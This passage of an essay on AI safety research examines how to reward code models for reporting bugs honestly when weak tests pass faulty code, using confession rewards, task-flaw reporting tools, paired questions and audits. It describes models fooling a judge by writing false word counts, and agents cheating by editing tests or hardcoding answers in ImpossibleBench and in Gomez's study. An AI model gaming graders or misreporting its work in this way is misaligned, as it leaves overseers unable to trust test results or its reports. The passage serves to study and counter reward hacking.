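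One test of this used a deliberately weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the confessions' accuracy rose steadily to nearly 100%.

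This is the best evidence that a grader too weak to assess the work can still reward honest reports about it. But a subtle bug can take much more effort to confirm than a wrong word count, which anyone can check once it is pointed out. In the published example, the model's reasoning also included a note that its counts might not be exact, so it had a specific reason to doubt its answer.

The method seems to work less well on honest mistakes, which account for many software bugs. Barak and colleagues report that models fail to confess more often when they went wrong through genuine confusion than when they did so intentionally. *The Verification Horizon* draws a related distinction between false passes that result from gaps in the tests and those that an agent obtains by exploiting leaked information. An agent that exploits a leak can describe what it did, whereas a model that wrote the faulty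 median function may never have considered even-length lists.

If the model notices the bug while writing its report, a confession reward could still help, because [1, 2, 3, 4] is evidence that is easy to provide and check. If the model never notices the bug, it has nothing to confess, but the reward might encourage it to check its code more carefully. That would happen only if the judge catches enough false claims to make the extra work worthwhile.

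The judge might rarely catch false claims that code is correct when the bugs are subtle. Suppose it accepts 97% of these claims, because it can't find the bugs itself, and 90% of true bug reports. A false claim then earns more on average than an honest bug report. Showing the judge that the code passed its tests could widen this gap, because the judge might take the result as evidence against the bug report. A developer should probably have the judge assess the model's evidence without seeing the test result.

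Confessions require an extra output and an extra judgment for every attempt. The judge doesn't need the right answer in advance, so OpenAI can use the method across its ordinary training tasks. A model might game the method by listing many possible faults or making vague admissions such as "this may fail on some inputs". The judge would need to require specific evidence and count false admissions as errors.

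Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training on several evaluations unlike the training tasks. Training generally made the model more likely to admit misbehavior when it had misbehaved, and changed its confessions little when it hadn't. The results were less clear on an evaluation of deliberate underperformance, mainly because the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. None of these results show how often a model would report an ordinary bug in code that had passed its tests.

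### Reporting a gap in the tests

A bug that the tests miss also reveals a fault in the tests, and a developer can reward the model for reporting that fault. *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, a proposal on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, would give models a tool for this during training. A model that finds a way to pass without solving the task could explain the flaw to a panel of judge models. If the judges accept the report, the model would receive more than the usual reward for passing, perhaps 110% of it. A person would then confirm the flaw and either fix the task or withdraw it.

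Under the proposal, the model would support its claim with two nearly identical submissions that both look wrong, only one of which uses the flaw and passes. For a gap in the median tests, the model could provide simpler evidence by submitting the repaired function and attaching the faulty one with the list [1, 2, 3, 4]. The developer would run the faulty function on the hidden tests and, if it passed, could add the list as a new test.

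This avoids rewarding the model for leaving bugs in, because the report is true whichever function the model submits for the task. The model also doesn't need to see the hidden tests, but it does have to guess which mistakes they miss. A model trained this way would practice predicting gaps in tests, which could also help it exploit them. The proposal acknowledges a similar risk, that its training might improve a model's hacking skills.

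A small bonus may not be enough if judges sometimes reject valid reports. If a report replaces the submission and earns nothing when rejected, a reward of 1.1 for an accepted report beats a certain pass, which earns 1, only when judges accept more than 91% of valid reports. The proposal reduces this risk by letting the model try the task again, without the reporting option, after an occasional rejected report.

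A model could game the system by reporting every task. To discourage that, the proposal would mix in tasks whose tests the developer believes are sound. A model that often reported flaws in those tasks would lose reward or temporarily lose access to the tool. Other tasks would contain a known flaw, and a model that exploited it instead of reporting it would receive a severe penalty. That penalty would be too harsh for ordinary bugs, because a model can pass weak tests without knowing about the gap.

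A reader of the proposal asked how a developer could punish an exploit discovered only later in training, after the model had changed. The suggested fix was to return to an earlier saved version of the model, correct the score and continue from there. That could waste a lot of training, in addition to the cost of the judges and human reviewers.

The proposal is presented as "untested but seems plausible", but two studies have given models similar options without training the models to use them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. On software-repair tasks changed this way, letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

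In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight newer models nine programming problems with faulty tests. Gomez measured cheating by how often the models hardcoded answers or changed the test files. Each condition had 360 attempts.

| Available to the agent | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither a reporting tool nor a written policy | 23.6% |
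| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and the other two were Gemini models. The share of problems solved hardly changed, at 50.6% with neither and 52.5% with both. The model that used the tool most didn't appear to use it to give up, since its attempts with a report ran longer than its other attempts.

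Gomez puts the accuracy of the reports at 99.4%, compared with 85.8% for concerns found by monitoring the models' reasoning and code comments. We can infer little from the 99.4% figure about false alarms on sound tasks, because every problem on which the models had the tool was known to be faulty. The models also tried nine sound problems, but without the tool.

The faulty tests in both studies also mostly reject correct solutions rather than accept wrong ones. An agent that solves the problem properly still fails, which gives it a reason to investigate. When weak tests accept the faulty median function, nothing prompts the model to look for a gap in them. The results therefore show that many models will use a reporting option when a task obstructs them, but not that they would report tests that are too lenient.

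OpenAI may try the idea in training. Gomez notes that after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation, OpenAI proposed training graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

### Asking two questions

A developer could also ask the model separately whether the code will pass the hidden tests and whether it is correct. The test result would determine the reward for the first answer only. For the faulty median function, the model could then state a 95% chance of passing and a 2% chance of being correct without losing reward for reporting the bug.

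The difference between the two figures is useful in itself. If correct code always passes, then

P(pass) − P(correct) = P(false pass)

In this example, the model's estimated chance of a false pass is 93%. A developer could use large differences to decide which programs to check first, which would take little computation beyond generating a second short answer.

No experiment described here has tested this design, and the unrewarded answer could easily become a copy of the rewarded one. In the early batch of 1,000 programs from the earlier table, the right answers to the two questions differ on only 60. A model that always repeated its first answer would rarely give an inconsistent result, and training would not correct it. Because the same parameters produce both answers, rewarding one may also shift the other. In *Honesty Is a Race*, updates on one type of function strongly affected verdicts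 on another, although the study didn't test two questions about the same function.

Audits could determine a separate reward for the question about correctness. They are much more effective when this question is asked separately than when the model gives a single verdict. Suppose auditors check a share *a* of programs, and the tests determine the reward for the rest. When the model knows the tests will miss a bug, a single verdict of "wrong" earns *a* on average and "correct" earns 1 − *a*. Honesty earns more only if auditors check over half of the programs, or if the developer gives audited programs extra weight. With an audit rate of 10%, each audited program would have to count more than nine times as much as an unaudited one.

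Suppose the developer asks about correctness separately and rewards that answer only on audited programs. For a false pass, answering "wrong" then earns *a* on average, and answering "correct" earns nothing. Any audit rate above zero therefore favors the honest answer, because passing the tests no longer earns a reward for the false one. Learning would still be slow at a low rate, since a random audit of 100 programs from the early batch would include only about six false passes.

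Auditing only the programs where the model's two answers differ would find false passes more efficiently, but a model could avoid those audits by giving the same answer twice, so the developer would also need random audits. An experiment could compare a single verdict, two questions without audits, and two questions with audits, then count how many confirmed bugs the model reports in its passing code and how many correct programs it calls wrong.

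### Leaving weak suites out

The simplest option is to keep using weak tests to reward code but stop using them to reward self-assessments. A model could then report that the median function fails on even-length lists without changing its reward. It would gain nothing by fitting its verdict to the tests on that task, but it would also have no direct incentive to be honest.

A developer first has to find the weak suites. One possible way is Zhang's check before the MBPP training run, which used sampled programs and extra tests to flag tasks. Zhang didn't train models to assess their code, but in a run that did, dropping the self-assessment reward on the flagged tasks would have removed most of the suspect labels.

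Extra tests do less harm when a developer uses them to flag suspect tasks than when they determine the reward directly, because they can have faults of their own, as Zhang's did. A faulty test that flags a sound task by mistake loses the developer some training data, but one that determines the reward can teach the model to call correct code wrong.

Excluding tasks could still discard a lot of accurate data, because even weak tests label most programs correctly. If the early batch came from excluded tasks, the developer would avoid 60 misleading labels but lose 940 accurate ones, including those on 340 wrong programs that the tests caught. In the later batch, exclusion would avoid 30 misleading labels and lose 970 accurate ones. But the case for exclusion is stronger in the later batch, because the tests mislabel 30 of the 50 wrong programs, and training on those labels teaches the model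 to hide bugs.

Dropping the reward only when a program passes would keep more data, but "wrong" would then be the only verdict that could earn a reward, so the model would learn to give that verdict for every program. The developer therefore has to exclude the whole task if its tests are weak. Training would then concentrate on tasks that are easy to test thoroughly, such as short functions with precise specifications. It is unknown whether honesty learned on those tasks would carry over to large projects with vague requirements.

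Some tasks can be excluded without any loss of coding skill. Zhang and colleagues point out that when tests reject every reasonable fix, all attempts earn zero, so the model learns nothing about coding from the task. A self-assessment reward would still train the model to call every one of those fixes wrong.
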